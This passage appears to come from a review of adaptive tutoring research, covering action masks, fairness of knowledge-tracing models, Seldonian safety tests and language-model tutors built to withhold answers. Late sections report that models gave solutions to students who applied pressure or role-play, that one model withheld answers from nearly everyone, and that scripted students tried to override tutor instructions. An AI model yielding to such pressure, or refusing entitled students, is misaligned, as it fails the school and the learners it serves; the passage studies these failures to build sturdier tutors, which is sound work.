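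After four sessions over two weeks, average test scores rose from 6.74 to 9.38 out of 20 with ZPDES and from 6.83 to 8.36 with the fixed sequence. Both versions limited what a child could do next, so the trial compared a widening set of activities with a very narrow one. ZPDES also chose differently within its set, and the trial did not separate the effects of these two differences. Neither Clément and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues compared the same tutor with and without a mask.

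### Masks that are too strict

A mask can speed up training by leaving fewer actions to try, but an unnecessarily strict mask limits what the tutor can achieve. In *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021) tried 13 prerequisite graphs as masks for a tutor that chose among 51 algebra problems. They simulated the students with a neural network fitted to records from 3,274 ASSISTments users. With the strictest graph, the tutor improved quickly but levelled off far below the best result.

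Mu and colleagues' own method trains with all the graphs and gradually drops those that do badly. Without any graph, training took more than 20 times as many sessions to reach 90% of the best result. The method suits advisory graphs but not hard constraints, because it can drop a rule when a less restricted tutor earns more reward. If that reward is engagement, it could drop the rules that protect learning.

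When students choose their own work, a mask affects some of them much more than others. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) used data from 261 real students to simulate students who picked their next skill. Cautious simulated students, who always picked the skill on which a poor performance would lower their estimated mastery least, did the most surplus practice. Limiting the choice of skills by estimated mastery reduced surplus practice for students with poor strategies and changed little for those who already chose well. The researchers used a simulation partly because classroom tests of such limits are costly and may give some students a poor version of them.

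### When a topic closes again or no action is left

A mask uses estimated mastery, so it inherits the learner model's errors. It can also close a topic that a student has already started. In the earlier BKT example, four correct answers raised the estimate to 0.972. If the student then gets a review task wrong, the estimate falls to 0.909, and the mask closes every topic that requires an estimate of at least 0.95 for that skill.

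When a threshold determines which concepts are open, the set of open concepts need not grow on average even if average mastery does not fall, contrary to what Olukola and Rahimi argue. From an estimate of 0.972, the average estimate after the next task rises to 0.975, yet there is a 22% chance that the dependent topics will close. A designer can avoid such interruptions by keeping a topic open once it has opened, but the tutor would then ignore later evidence that the student lacks a prerequisite.

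A mask can also forbid every action. MC-CPO assumes that at least one action is always allowed, because every course has some concept without prerequisites. That is reasonable if the only rule is about prerequisites, but several rules together can rule out every action. In the example with three skills, suppose that one rule forbids more practice on mastered skills and another allows at most ten tasks on any skill. If the student has mastered linear equations and has done ten tasks on factorising without mastering it, and the prerequisite rule still forbids quadratics, the tutor has no allowed task to choose.

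When all three tasks are forbidden, the formula for the mask divides by zero. The usual way of programming the mask can hide this problem. If the software replaces all three scores with the same huge negative number, each forbidden task gets a probability of one-third, and the tutor would set one of them without any error message.

Before the policy chooses, the software should check whether any actions are allowed. If none are, it should take a fallback action, such as calling the teacher. No other rule may forbid this fallback or whatever the student does while waiting.

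## Fairness across groups of students, and guarantees with a stated error rate

An action mask applies the same rules to every student, but the same rules can affect groups of students differently. For example, a prerequisite rule holds back a group whose mastery the learner model underrates. Research on fairness in tutoring asks at least three separate questions about groups, and a tutor can do well on one and badly on another:

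- Are the learner model's predictions equally accurate for each group?
- Do the groups end up knowing the same amount?
- Does a new policy leave any group worse off than the old one did?

### Definitions of a fair prediction

Even the first question has several versions. Suppose that 69 of 100 students in one group would answer a question correctly, compared with 78 of 100 in another. Three common definitions of fairness make different demands on a model that predicts these answers:

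- **Statistical parity:** the model predicts a right answer equally often in both groups.
- **Equalised odds:** among students who answer correctly, the model predicted success equally often in both groups, and the same holds among students who answer incorrectly.
- **Calibration:** a predicted probability means the same in both groups. Of the students to whom the model gives an 80% chance, 80% answer correctly, whichever group they belong to.

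A perfect model would predict 69 right answers in the first group and 78 in the second. It would satisfy equalised odds and calibration but fail statistical parity. A model that predicted the same number in both groups would be wrong about at least nine students. When groups differ in their answers, the designer has to decide which definition of fairness matters most.

Other definitions concern what the software does. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) describes one called causal discrimination, under which a lender must make the same decision about two applicants who differ only in race. A school could similarly send a language-model tutor the same wrong answer under different student names, or the same question in different dialects, and compare the help it offers. This check needs no test scores, but it would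 not reveal a problem if the tutor gave everyone the same explanation and one group found it harder to follow.

An educational recommender can suggest the same courses equally often to two groups of students and still benefit one group more. For example, if it suggests an advanced course to both groups, but many students in one group lack the prerequisites, that group benefits less. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out that most earlier work on fairness in contextual bandits dealt with how often the algorithms choose each option or how they treat individuals, not with differences in the rewards that groups receive.

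### Reading ability and mathematics estimates

In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (2025), Stinar, Lee and colleagues applied several of these definitions to MATHia, the US mathematics tutor that uses BKT. They analysed two school years of records from 8,549 students in one district, covering the 50 most widely practised skills. They used an existing model to estimate each student's reading ability from an introductory exercise in MATHia, and classed the lowest quarter as emerging readers.

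The table compares how often students answered correctly on the first attempt, without a hint, with how often BKT predicted they would. The researchers call this "first-answer mastery", although a single right answer is usually far from enough to reach the mastery threshold.

| School year | Group | Actual rate | BKT's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Emerging readers | 68.7% | 70.8% |
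| 2021–22 | Other students | 77.6% | 75.2% |
| 2022–23 | Emerging readers | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| 2022–23 | Other students | 74.8% | 73.3% |

The typical size of BKT's errors did not differ significantly between the groups, so in that sense the model was unbiased on average. But compared with the students' actual answers, BKT on average overrated emerging readers and underrated the others, so it predicted a smaller gap than the real one. This may not have helped emerging readers, because a tutor that overrates students moves them on too early. Stinar and colleagues describe the model as slightly biased toward predicting lower knowledge for emerging readers, which is correct under statistical parity because that criterion compares only the predictions.

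The averages also hid large differences between skills. BKT's predictions were lower for emerging readers than for other students on 36 of the 50 skills. The gap was about 26 percentage points for applying exponents and 17 for identifying units, but less than one point for a skill in geometric transformations. Part of such a gap may reflect a real difference in the students' answers. But even among students whose answers were equally right or wrong, BKT predicted success less often for emerging readers, by an average of 18 points for exponents and 9 for units. BKT has no information about reading ability, so this difference must come from the students' earlier answers.

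The researchers then tried a standard remedy called reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the data. It changed almost nothing, and the gap for exponents stayed at 26 points. This is not very surprising, because BKT still uses the same four numbers per skill for all students. Stinar and colleagues suggest adding a separate reading skill to steps that require a lot of reading. A student who misread a question would then lose less credit for the mathematics.

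The reading estimate is a weakness of the study. It is based on students' first attempts, repeated attempts and hint requests in MATHia, so it may partly identify students who struggle with the software for other reasons. It also cannot distinguish students who are learning English from those who have difficulty reading in any language.

### Equal accuracy with unequal teaching

A model can predict equally well for two groups of students, yet tutoring based on it can teach them very different amounts. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) demonstrated this with 400 simulated students and 20 skills. Half the students had a 0.1 chance of learning a skill at each task, and the other half 0.3. The slower group also had a higher chance of guessing correctly (0.4 instead of 0.2).

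The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They compared a single BKT model that had almost the same AUC for both groups with separate models that used each group's true parameter values. The tutor always stopped teaching a skill when the estimated probability that the student knew it reached 0.95.

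| Model | Group | AUC | Skills learned | Tasks for 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, equal accuracy | Slower | 0.672 | 28.7% | 61 |
| One model, equal accuracy | Faster | 0.673 | 74.7% | 64 |
| Each group's own model | Slower | 0.739 | 96.1% | 308 |
| Each group's own model | Faster | 0.671 | 96.4% | 105 |

The shared model taught so little because it assumed a learning probability of 0.65 and a slip rate of 0.4. With those values, BKT's estimate is 0.65 after the first task, whatever the student answers. A right answer to the second task raises it to 0.97, and the student moves on. Even a student who gets six tasks in a row wrong reaches 0.956, because the model treats wrong answers as likely slips and assumes that students learn quickly.

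Students therefore got only about three tasks per skill. In three tasks, a student with a learning probability of 0.1 has a 27% chance of learning the skill, and a student with a probability of 0.3 has a 66% chance. These figures are close to what the simulation found. The AUC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions, and a model can rank answers reasonably well even when all its mastery estimates are far too high.

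A designer who chose the model with equal accuracy would have picked the worse tutor for both groups. The separate models had less equal AUC, but both groups learned about 96% of the skills with them. The slower group took 15 tasks per skill and the faster group took five, so the slower group had to spend more time to learn the same amount.

Tschiatschek and colleagues define an equitable tutor as one that teaches every student all the skills in the shortest time possible for that student. Without the time requirement, a tutor could qualify by giving everyone endless practice. The researchers accept that no real tutor can fully meet this definition, because the tutor would have to know from the start how each student learns.

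Their own model, Bayesian-Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (B²KT), tries to find this out during teaching. It considers several possible sets of BKT numbers, θ, and weights each set by how well it fits the student's answers so far:

P(skill known | answers) = Σ P(skill known | θ, answers) × P(θ | answers),

where the sum runs over the possible sets.

Suppose a new student is equally likely to be one of Doroudi and Brunskill's slow learners, with a learning probability of 0.05, or one of their fast learners, with 0.3. If the student gets the first three tasks on a skill wrong, the probability that they are a slow learner rises from 50% to 62%. If the same happens on five skills, it reaches 92%. The model assumes that a student learns every skill at the same speed, so evidence from one skill improves the estimates for the next.

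With 20 skills to teach and the same parameters for every student, ordinary BKT taught slow learners 94.5% of the skills in 467 tasks and fast learners 99.7% in 170. B²KT taught both groups 96.7%, using 493 tasks for slow learners and 120 for fast learners. Ordinary BKT achieved almost the same results as B²KT when it was given the correct parameters for each group. With only one skill to teach, B²KT had little data on each student, and its results hardly differed from those of ordinary BKT.

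B²KT also worked fairly well for a type of student not included in its model. For learners with a probability of 0.18, it taught 94.2% of the skills, slightly below the 95% target. It uses only students' answers, so a school would not need to record their race, gender or reading level. However, Tschiatschek and colleagues tested it only on simulated students who learned exactly as BKT assumes. A real student may be quick at algebra and slow at geometry, and the model's estimate from one would then be wrong for the other.

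Equal accuracy does not protect students with other kinds of model either. The researchers also tried a neural network whose AUC was similar for slow and fast learners (0.676 and 0.655). The tutor based on it taught slow learners only 8% of the skills and fast learners only 10%, because it kept setting tasks on the same skill.

### Do different students need different help?

The evidence is mixed on whether different groups of students benefit from different kinds of help. If they do, a policy that is best on average may be wrong for a small group. Otherwise, a single policy is simpler and easier to check.

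Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) reported an early encouraging result in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*. Children in grades 3 to 5 learned about volume in an online story, where a chat character chose among a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement and a simple acknowledgement. Reinforcement learning trained the character's policy, mainly on gains in test scores. The control group did the same mathematics without the story or the character.

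In the first experiment, with 326 children, average scores out of 8 rose by 0.84 with the tutor and 0.44 without it, but the difference was not significant. Children who had scored 0 to 2 on the first test gained about two points with the tutor, more than similar children in the control group. A second experiment with 35 children from a broader population showed the same pattern.

These subgroups were small, with 41 low scorers using the tutor in the first experiment and seven in the second. None of the subgroup differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The trained policy treated children differently, for instance by giving more direct hints to those with high first scores. But the control group had no character, so the experiments cannot show whether this personalisation caused the larger gains.

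A much larger study found little benefit from personalisation. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, worked with the nonprofit CK-12. After a wrong answer, its free science courses offer a hint, an explanatory paragraph or definitions of key words, and the student then tries the question again. For each question, the researchers used data from students given randomly chosen help to find which option worked best on average.

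The choice of help made a large difference. On one biology question about membrane proteins, 31% of students succeeded at the second attempt without help, compared with 69% after one hint and 26% after another. In a live test covering over 166,000 practice sessions, always giving the option that the trained policy preferred raised second-attempt success in biology to 68.3%, from 58.5% with randomly chosen help.

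Schmucker and colleagues then tested whether choosing help for each student would improve outcomes further. Using records of past sessions, they compared 7,548 forms of help with the best option for students overall. Personalising significantly improved second-attempt success for three of the 7,548 and students' estimated ability for one. It did not significantly improve session completion rates for any of them.

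Personalisation can improve results only when the best choice differs between students, not just the size of the benefit. If a paragraph raises weaker students' success by 20 percentage points and stronger students' by 5, both groups should get it. The CK-12 data contained some differences in benefit, but few were large enough to change the best choice.

This finding may not hold for other subjects or groups. Most of the CK-12 questions tested recall, and the researchers suggest that students may differ more on questions that require deeper understanding. The student features, such as ability estimates and response times, came from work in the software and did not include race, gender or first language. In an earlier experiment, Prihar, Sales and Heffernan (2023, *A Bandit You Can Trust*) found that students with high knowledge benefited from different content than students with low knowledge.

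### How RobinHood tests a new policy

A policy that is good for students overall can still harm a group of them, so a designer may want evidence against such harm before releasing the policy. Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, can provide this evidence through probabilistic constraints. They find a policy with one part of the data and test it on the rest. Metevier and colleagues built a version called RobinHood for single choices, such as which tutorial a student should get. It learns from records of past choices and their results.

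The user writes the rule as a formula, g, and sets the tolerated probability of error, δ. RobinHood uses the test data to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It returns the policy if that bound is zero or less, and "no solution found" otherwise.

A rule that protects a group from lower scores could be

g = current average − expected average under the new policy − ε,

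where ε is the decline that the school will accept. With a current average of 6 out of 10 and an ε of 0.5, any policy with an expected average of at least 5.5 satisfies the rule. RobinHood lets the user build other rules from averages and error rates with ordinary arithmetic, and apply several rules at once.

The separate test data matter because a search through many policies will find some that look safe by luck. If 20 harmful policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. RobinHood submits only one policy to the final test. During the search, it also doubles its margins for error to make it less likely to pick a policy that will fail.

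The records come from the old policy, so the algorithm has to estimate how students would have done under the new one. It gives each record a weight equal to the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice divided by the old policy's. If the old policy chose two tutorials equally often and the new one always chooses the first, records of the first and second tutorials get weights of 2 and 0. If the old policy almost never chose an action, the records provide very little evidence about it, however many students the school has.

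"No solution found" can mean that the rules conflict, that no acceptable policy exists, or that there is too little data. Metevier and colleagues prove that if an acceptable policy exists, then under certain conditions the probability of this answer falls to zero as the amount of data grows. They do not prove how much data is needed.

The same approach can enforce rules about prediction errors. Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict their university grades. Three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In a second test, the task was to predict whether students would average above 3.0. The Seldonian method enforced five definitions of fairness, one at a time, while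 two existing methods designed for fairness each failed at least one.

### The tutorial experiment

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a short lesson about an invented arithmetic operation, A $ B. To compute it, a learner divides A by 10, rounds up and multiplies by B, so 16 $ 4 is 8. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each got a randomly chosen tutorial and then answered ten questions.

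The rules allowed men's expected score to fall by up to 0.5 points but did not allow women's to fall. Each rule had a 5% limit on the probability of error. The first experiment used two ordinary tutorials and roughly equal numbers of men and women. The best policy for scores did not conflict with the rules, and RobinHood's scores were similar to those of two standard methods, POEM and Offset Tree.

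For the second experiment, the researchers added a deliberately biased tutorial. It explained the operation clearly to men and gave women a false definition, so men scored high and women scored close to zero. The researchers also reweighted the data to represent a population of 80% men, which made the biased tutorial the best on average. For example, if men score 9 and women 0 with the biased tutorial, while everyone scores 6 with an honest one, the biased tutorial averages 7.2.

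POEM and Offset Tree often chose the biased tutorial, even with more data. RobinHood usually found a policy that performed well and followed the rules once it had enough data. Another method tested had the same rules but used all the data both to find a policy and to check it. With too little data, this method broke the rules far more often than the 5% limit allowed. The amount of data it needed to become reliable differed in each experiment, so a user would not know when to trust it.

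The researchers ran each tutoring experiment 30 times, which is too few to confirm a 5% error rate directly. Even if a method never failed in 30 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 9.5% (at 95% confidence). Support for the 5% limit therefore comes mainly from the proof. The proof holds only approximately for these experiments, because the safety test used methods such as Student's t-test, which assumes that group averages follow a normal distribution.

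The rules protected each group only from a decline in its average score. Women's current average included the scores of women who had received the false definition, so it was lower than it would have been with accurate tutorials alone. A policy that kept giving women the false tutorial as often as before would have satisfied both rules. For stronger protection, a school could set a minimum score for each group or a maximum gap between groups, but RobinHood might then find no solution.

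The experiment also covered only two groups, because too few participants gave their gender as "other" for the researchers to include them. Crowd workers learning an invented operation for a few minutes are a weak substitute for students who use a tutor for a year. RobinHood may also be hard to use with a real tutor's records because its search method scales poorly to large datasets with many variables, according to *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*.

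Peer reviewers raised further concerns in comments that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. One wrote that whether a solution is fair depends on much more than the statistics of a model, including how people build and use it. Another pointed out that the guarantee assumes that the records are independent. Students in a school are not independent, because classmates share a teacher. If a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, 1,000 students in 40 classes of 25 provide about as much information as 170 independent students.

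### Why small groups are the hardest to protect

The safety test subtracts a margin for error from the new policy's observed result, and this margin depends on the number of students in the group. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives

margin = (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where scores range from a to b, n is the number of students and δ is the tolerated probability of error. The formula makes no assumption about how scores are spread within the range. For scores from 0 to 10 and a δ of 0.05, the margins are as follows. The last column gives the t-test margin for a group whose scores have an SD of 2 points.

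| Students from the group in the test data | Hoeffding margin | t-test margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2 points | 0.62 points |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 0.33 points |
| 600 | 0.5 points | 0.13 points |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | 0.10 points |

Suppose a group's average is 6 and the school will accept no decline. With Hoeffding's margin, the new policy needs an average of at least 8.2 to pass with 30 students, or 6.4 with 1,000. Even a policy that raised the group's true average by one point would almost never pass with 30 students, and would pass only about 13% of the time with 100.

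The same policy would pass the t-test about 85% of the time with only 30 students, but the test can miss rare failures. For example, a new tutorial might not work with the screen readers that 5% of a group use. A sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of these students. The scores would then look good and vary little, so the t-test's margin would be small. Hoeffding's wider margin allows for low scores that have not yet appeared in the data.

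The real margins are often wider than those in the table. RobinHood's experiments used 60% of the training data for the safety test, so a group needs 50 students to have 30 in the test. Protecting more groups can widen the margins further. With ten groups and a 5% limit for each, the chance of wrongly approving harm to at least one group could be as high as 50%. The school could keep the overall limit at 5% by allowing 0.5% per group, but this would increase the margin for 30 students from 2.2 to 3.0 points.

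A school with a small group could accept a decline of 0.5 points, which lowers the required average by the same amount but permits real harm. Combining five years of records for a group of 30 would reduce the margin to 1.0 point, if the students and the software had changed little in that time. Neighbouring schools could also pool their records, although their students may differ in ways that affect the result.

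If a group is too small to test, a strict rule keeps the old policy for everyone. This protects the group only if the old policy was already good for it. The school can instead leave the group out of the rule, as the tutorial experiment did with participants who chose "other", but then the guarantee does not cover those students. A school that does this should record that it has not tested the policy for them, because readers of a report that lists only the groups that passed could easily assume the untested group is protected too.

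## Making a language-model tutor withhold the answer

An action mask works because the tutor chooses from a short list, so software can check every item before the tutor chooses. A language-model tutor writes its replies word by word, with no practical limit on what it can write, so software can't check every possible reply in advance. In the Taipei programming course, separate software chose the problems, so a mask could have restricted that choice but not the chatbot's conversation with the student.

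It is also hard to say when a tutor has given the answer. Suppose a student must find the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor might point out that parallel lines have equal slopes, then that the new equation has the form 2x − 3y + c = 0, and then that substituting the point gives c. None of these replies contains the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, but together they leave the student only arithmetic to do. Even a tutor that only accepts or rejects guesses reveals the answer to a four-option question within three guesses.

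### What a plain chatbot did to exam scores

The main evidence for withholding answers comes from a field experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 attended four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

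The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only books and notes. Another could also chat with GPT-4, which was told to help with the problem. The third had the same chat program, but it was told to give hints and never the full solution. The scores below for the two chatbot groups are the books-only average plus the estimated effect, from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

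| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Restricted tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with studying from books and notes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 10 points. The restricted tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its estimated effect on the exam was close to zero (−3 to +2 points).

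The restricted tutor differed from the plain chatbot in other ways besides withholding answers. For every problem, teachers gave it a correct solution, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. It also asked students to show their work before it helped. The plain chatbot had no solutions, and when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time.

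Bastani and colleagues argue that copying did more damage than these errors. Students mostly asked the plain chatbot for the answer or pasted in the question, and its reasoning errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on the matching exam problem. But their estimates are consistent with both explanations. For problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, which is not statistically significant. A clearer test would add a chatbot that has the teachers' solutions and is allowed to reveal them.

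Students did not notice the effects. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, so student surveys would have missed the harm. Those with the restricted tutor thought they had done better on the exam than students without it.

### Tying the limit to what a student knows

A ban on answers for everyone wastes the time of students who already know the material and only want to check a result. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, propose a rule that depends on the student. Let R be the set of concepts that a question requires, including all their prerequisites, and let s be the set of concepts the student has mastered. The tutor may give a direct solution only if

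R ⊆ s,

that is, if the student has mastered everything in R. Otherwise, the tutor must withhold the solution and write a reply that meets three conditions:

- It mentions only concepts in R.
- It teaches only concepts in R that the student has not mastered.
- It teaches at least one concept that the student is ready for, meaning one whose direct prerequisites the student has already mastered.

A student who has mastered linear equations but not factorising might ask for the solution to a quadratic equation. The tutor may mention all three topics. It must not reteach linear equations, and it must include factorising, because that is the only missing topic the student is ready for.

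The rule assumes that the software knows what the student has mastered. If a question requires ten concepts and the student has a 95% chance of knowing each one, the chance of knowing all ten is about 60%, assuming the chances are independent. A tutor that treated each estimate of 0.95 as mastery would give the solution to many students who lack at least one concept. The conditions also apply to each reply separately, so a tutor can still reveal a solution gradually over several replies.

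### Prompts and training under pressure

The simplest way to make a tutor withhold the answer is to instruct it to in the prompt, as in the Turkish experiment. Zhao and colleagues tested such instructions on 9,087 pairs, each combining a linear algebra question with a simulated student's state of knowledge. They also repeated the questions with added pressure, either discouraging the model from refusing or putting the request inside a role-play. The table shows how often each model withheld the solution when the student had not mastered the required concepts. For questions with pressure, it gives the worse of the two results. EduChat and SocraticLM are models trained specifically for tutoring.

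| Model | Ordinary question | Under pressure | Under pressure, with a separate gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 24% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| EduChat-32B | 89% | 6% | not tested |
| SocraticLM-8B | 5% | 2% | not tested |

When instructed only by a prompt, most models withheld the solution from students who asked normally but gave it to students who pushed. Some did well on ordinary questions only because they refused almost everyone. Qwen3-80B, for example, gave the solution to 1% of the students who were entitled to it.

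In these tests, training models to tutor did not make them reliably withhold answers. EduChat-32B revealed answers under pressure about as easily as the general models, and SocraticLM rarely withheld a solution. Both are fairly small, so the results do not show what a large model could do if trained specifically to resist pressure. Even if such training worked, a school would find a trained rule harder to inspect or change than a written one.

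The last column shows results with a gate that Zhao and colleagues added. One language model lists the concepts that the question requires, and a short program compares the list with the student's record. Another model then writes either a solution or a guiding question. On ordinary questions, every general model with this gate gave the solution to all students entitled to it.

The gate still leaked answers because only the comparison was ordinary code. The language models before and after it read the student's whole message, including the pressure to give the answer, so a persuasive message could distort the list of concepts or lead the model to write a solution when the gate was closed. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the smaller models followed instructions too poorly to benefit.

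### A checker that does not read the student's message

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university courses on data structures. The student's words do not influence the tutor's main decision. The design, from August 2026, sorts all possible help into eight levels.

| Rung | Most revealing help the tutor may give |
|---|---|
| 0 | Encouragement, with no new content |
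| 1 | A restatement of the problem |
| 2 | A pointer to the relevant concept, slide or definition |
| 3 | A leading question about the next step |
| 4 | A description of the approach in words, without code |
| 5 | A worked example of a different problem |
| 6 | An outline of the program with key lines left blank |
| 7 | The full solution |

At each turn, ordinary code uses the student's stored records to set a ceiling on this ladder. The ceiling is lower for students with higher mastery, so that they do more of the work themselves. During an exam on a topic, it drops almost to zero. Only an instructor can unlock rung 7.

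This is nearly the opposite of the rule in *SHAPE*. A student who had mastered everything would get the full solution under *SHAPE* and perhaps only a leading question from Pisan's tutor. The rules differ because Zhao and colleagues see further practice on mastered material as wasted, while Pisan expects the effort to make learning last. Neither tested the effect on real students' learning.

The code that sets the ceiling never reads the student's message, so a student cannot raise the ceiling with pleas or tricky wording. A small language model reads the message and passes the code only labels, such as the topic and whether the message contains code. If a student shows faulty code, the ceiling rises to at least rung 4, because a vaguer hint would be little use. A student could exploit this rule by pasting in any code, but would get only a description in words.

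The ceiling works like an action mask with eight entries. Keeping the reply below the ceiling is harder, and Pisan's tutor uses two further checks. A detector, also written in ordinary code, scans the reply for C++ solution code and removes any it finds before the student sees the reply. When the ceiling allows no code, the detector removes even short fragments. It misses solutions in some other forms, including plain prose.

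For risky turns, a second language model acts as a judge. It receives the ceiling, the draft reply and the course material, but not the student's message. If the draft reveals too much, the tutor rewrites it once. If the new draft still contains forbidden code, the software sends a ready-made pointer instead. The ceiling is exact, but the judge can make mistakes, so someone has to measure how often the tutor complies with the ceiling.

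Pisan used scripted students to test whether the tutor withheld the answer. Some asked honest questions about their code, while others demanded the solution, claimed to have permission or tried to override the tutor's instructions. Each run had about two dozen turns, and Pisan fixed the faults after each one.

| Run | Replies to honest requests that the judge sent back | Replies within the ceiling |
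|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54% (about 77% after correcting the measurement) |
| 2 | 43% | 96% |
| 3 | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

The first compliance score was too low because the stronger model that audited the replies had not seen the course material and counted genuine citations as violations. The real failures became subtler from run to run. At first the tutor gave away pieces of code. Later it obeyed the ban on code but named the exact bug, telling the student that they had written "less than or equal" where they needed "less than". Such a reply gives away the answer as surely as corrected code would, but the detector cannot catch it.

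The final scores are weak evidence of how the tutor would do in a real course. Even if all 24 replies in a run comply, the true failure rate could be as high as 12% (at 95% confidence). For honest requests, the first run's figures are consistent with three failures out of seven. With no failures out of seven, the true rate could still be as high as 35%. Pisan also tuned the tutor on the same kinds of scripted students used in the final test, so real students may find weaknesses that the scripts missed. Pisan makes no claim about learning and plans a controlled study with a later test taken without the tutor.

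### A person who approves each message

A human who approves each message can catch leaked answers that no detector recognises, and can also notice when the tutor withholds the answer too rigidly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial of this arrangement with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google language model trained for teaching, and Eedi is a mathematics platform with multiple-choice questions. LearnLM was instructed to ask short guiding questions and not give the answer. A human tutor read every draft and could send, edit or replace it.

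The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to live tutoring by chat. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM working with a human tutor's approval. Help began when a student got the first question of a unit wrong.

| Help after the wrong answer | Right on second attempt | Right on any remaining attempt in the unit | Right on first question of next unit |
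|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with approval | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The second attempt is a poor test of learning because it repeats the question the student has just discussed with the tutor. Performance on the next unit is better evidence. It was 5.5 percentage points higher after LearnLM sessions than after sessions with a human tutor alone, but the 95% range runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference may be zero.

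If a school returns to a short list of hints that experts write in advance, the software can control exactly what students see, but students might learn less. Students who got these hints did ten points worse on the next unit than students who had LearnLM sessions.

The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of the 926 changes they made, 44.3% (about 410, or one draft in nine) adjusted the pace of the conversation to avoid exasperating the student. Tutors described LearnLM asking students to explain answers they had already got right when they only wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of the changes adjusted the tone. The tutors' main contribution in this trial was therefore to soften the questioning, and a checker designed only to catch leaked answers would not detect the need for that.

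The tutors also reviewed the drafts they had changed after the trial and found five factual errors and no harmful content. They would have missed any errors in the drafts they had sent unchanged. Every LearnLM session had the same instruction to withhold answers, so the trial cannot show whether withholding helped.

Approval also requires a qualified tutor to be available throughout the lesson. Most of the tutors said LearnLM was most useful for letting them support several students at once, but the trial could not measure how many students each tutor could handle. According to Eedi's *Launched*, a second trial with 1,525 students in ten UK schools began in April 2026.

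### Students who leave a restricted tutor

A rule against giving answers has no effect on a student who switches to another chatbot. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students and six instructors about this in *Relying on LLMs*. They asked the students to review their recent chats and say whether they would accept a model that guided them instead of answering.

| Task | Students who discussed it | Students who said they would switch or stop using the model |
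|---|---|---|
| Generating essays and reports | 11 | 3 |
| Quizzes | 6 | 2 |
| Programming projects | 9 | 3 |

Six of the 16 students said they would leave if the restriction applied to at least one of these tasks. Many others disliked it but did not threaten to leave. All six students who discussed quizzes opposed a ban on answers, and seven of the 11 who generated essays wanted the complete text. Students who first drafted an outline were more open to guidance.

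Five of the six instructors strongly opposed submitting generated essays, even after students had edited them. Revising a draft, correcting a finished quiz and looking up information caused much less conflict. For those tasks, Lin and colleagues suggest that the model give the answer and then check that the student understands it. They recommend keeping the restriction for essay writing but making the guidance more sympathetic and game-like.

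The interviews show only what a few university students said they would do. In the Turkish experiment, students sent the restricted tutor more messages per problem than the plain chatbot, spent 13% more time with it and were willing to give up more exam time to have it. But its help was also more accurate, and during the lesson the students could not switch to another chatbot, which they could have done at home.

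Students can also ignore a tutor without going anywhere else. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy's language-model tutor, Khanmigo, in schools for two years. The median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The result does not show that withheld answers were the reason, but a tutor can have little effect on students who rarely use it.

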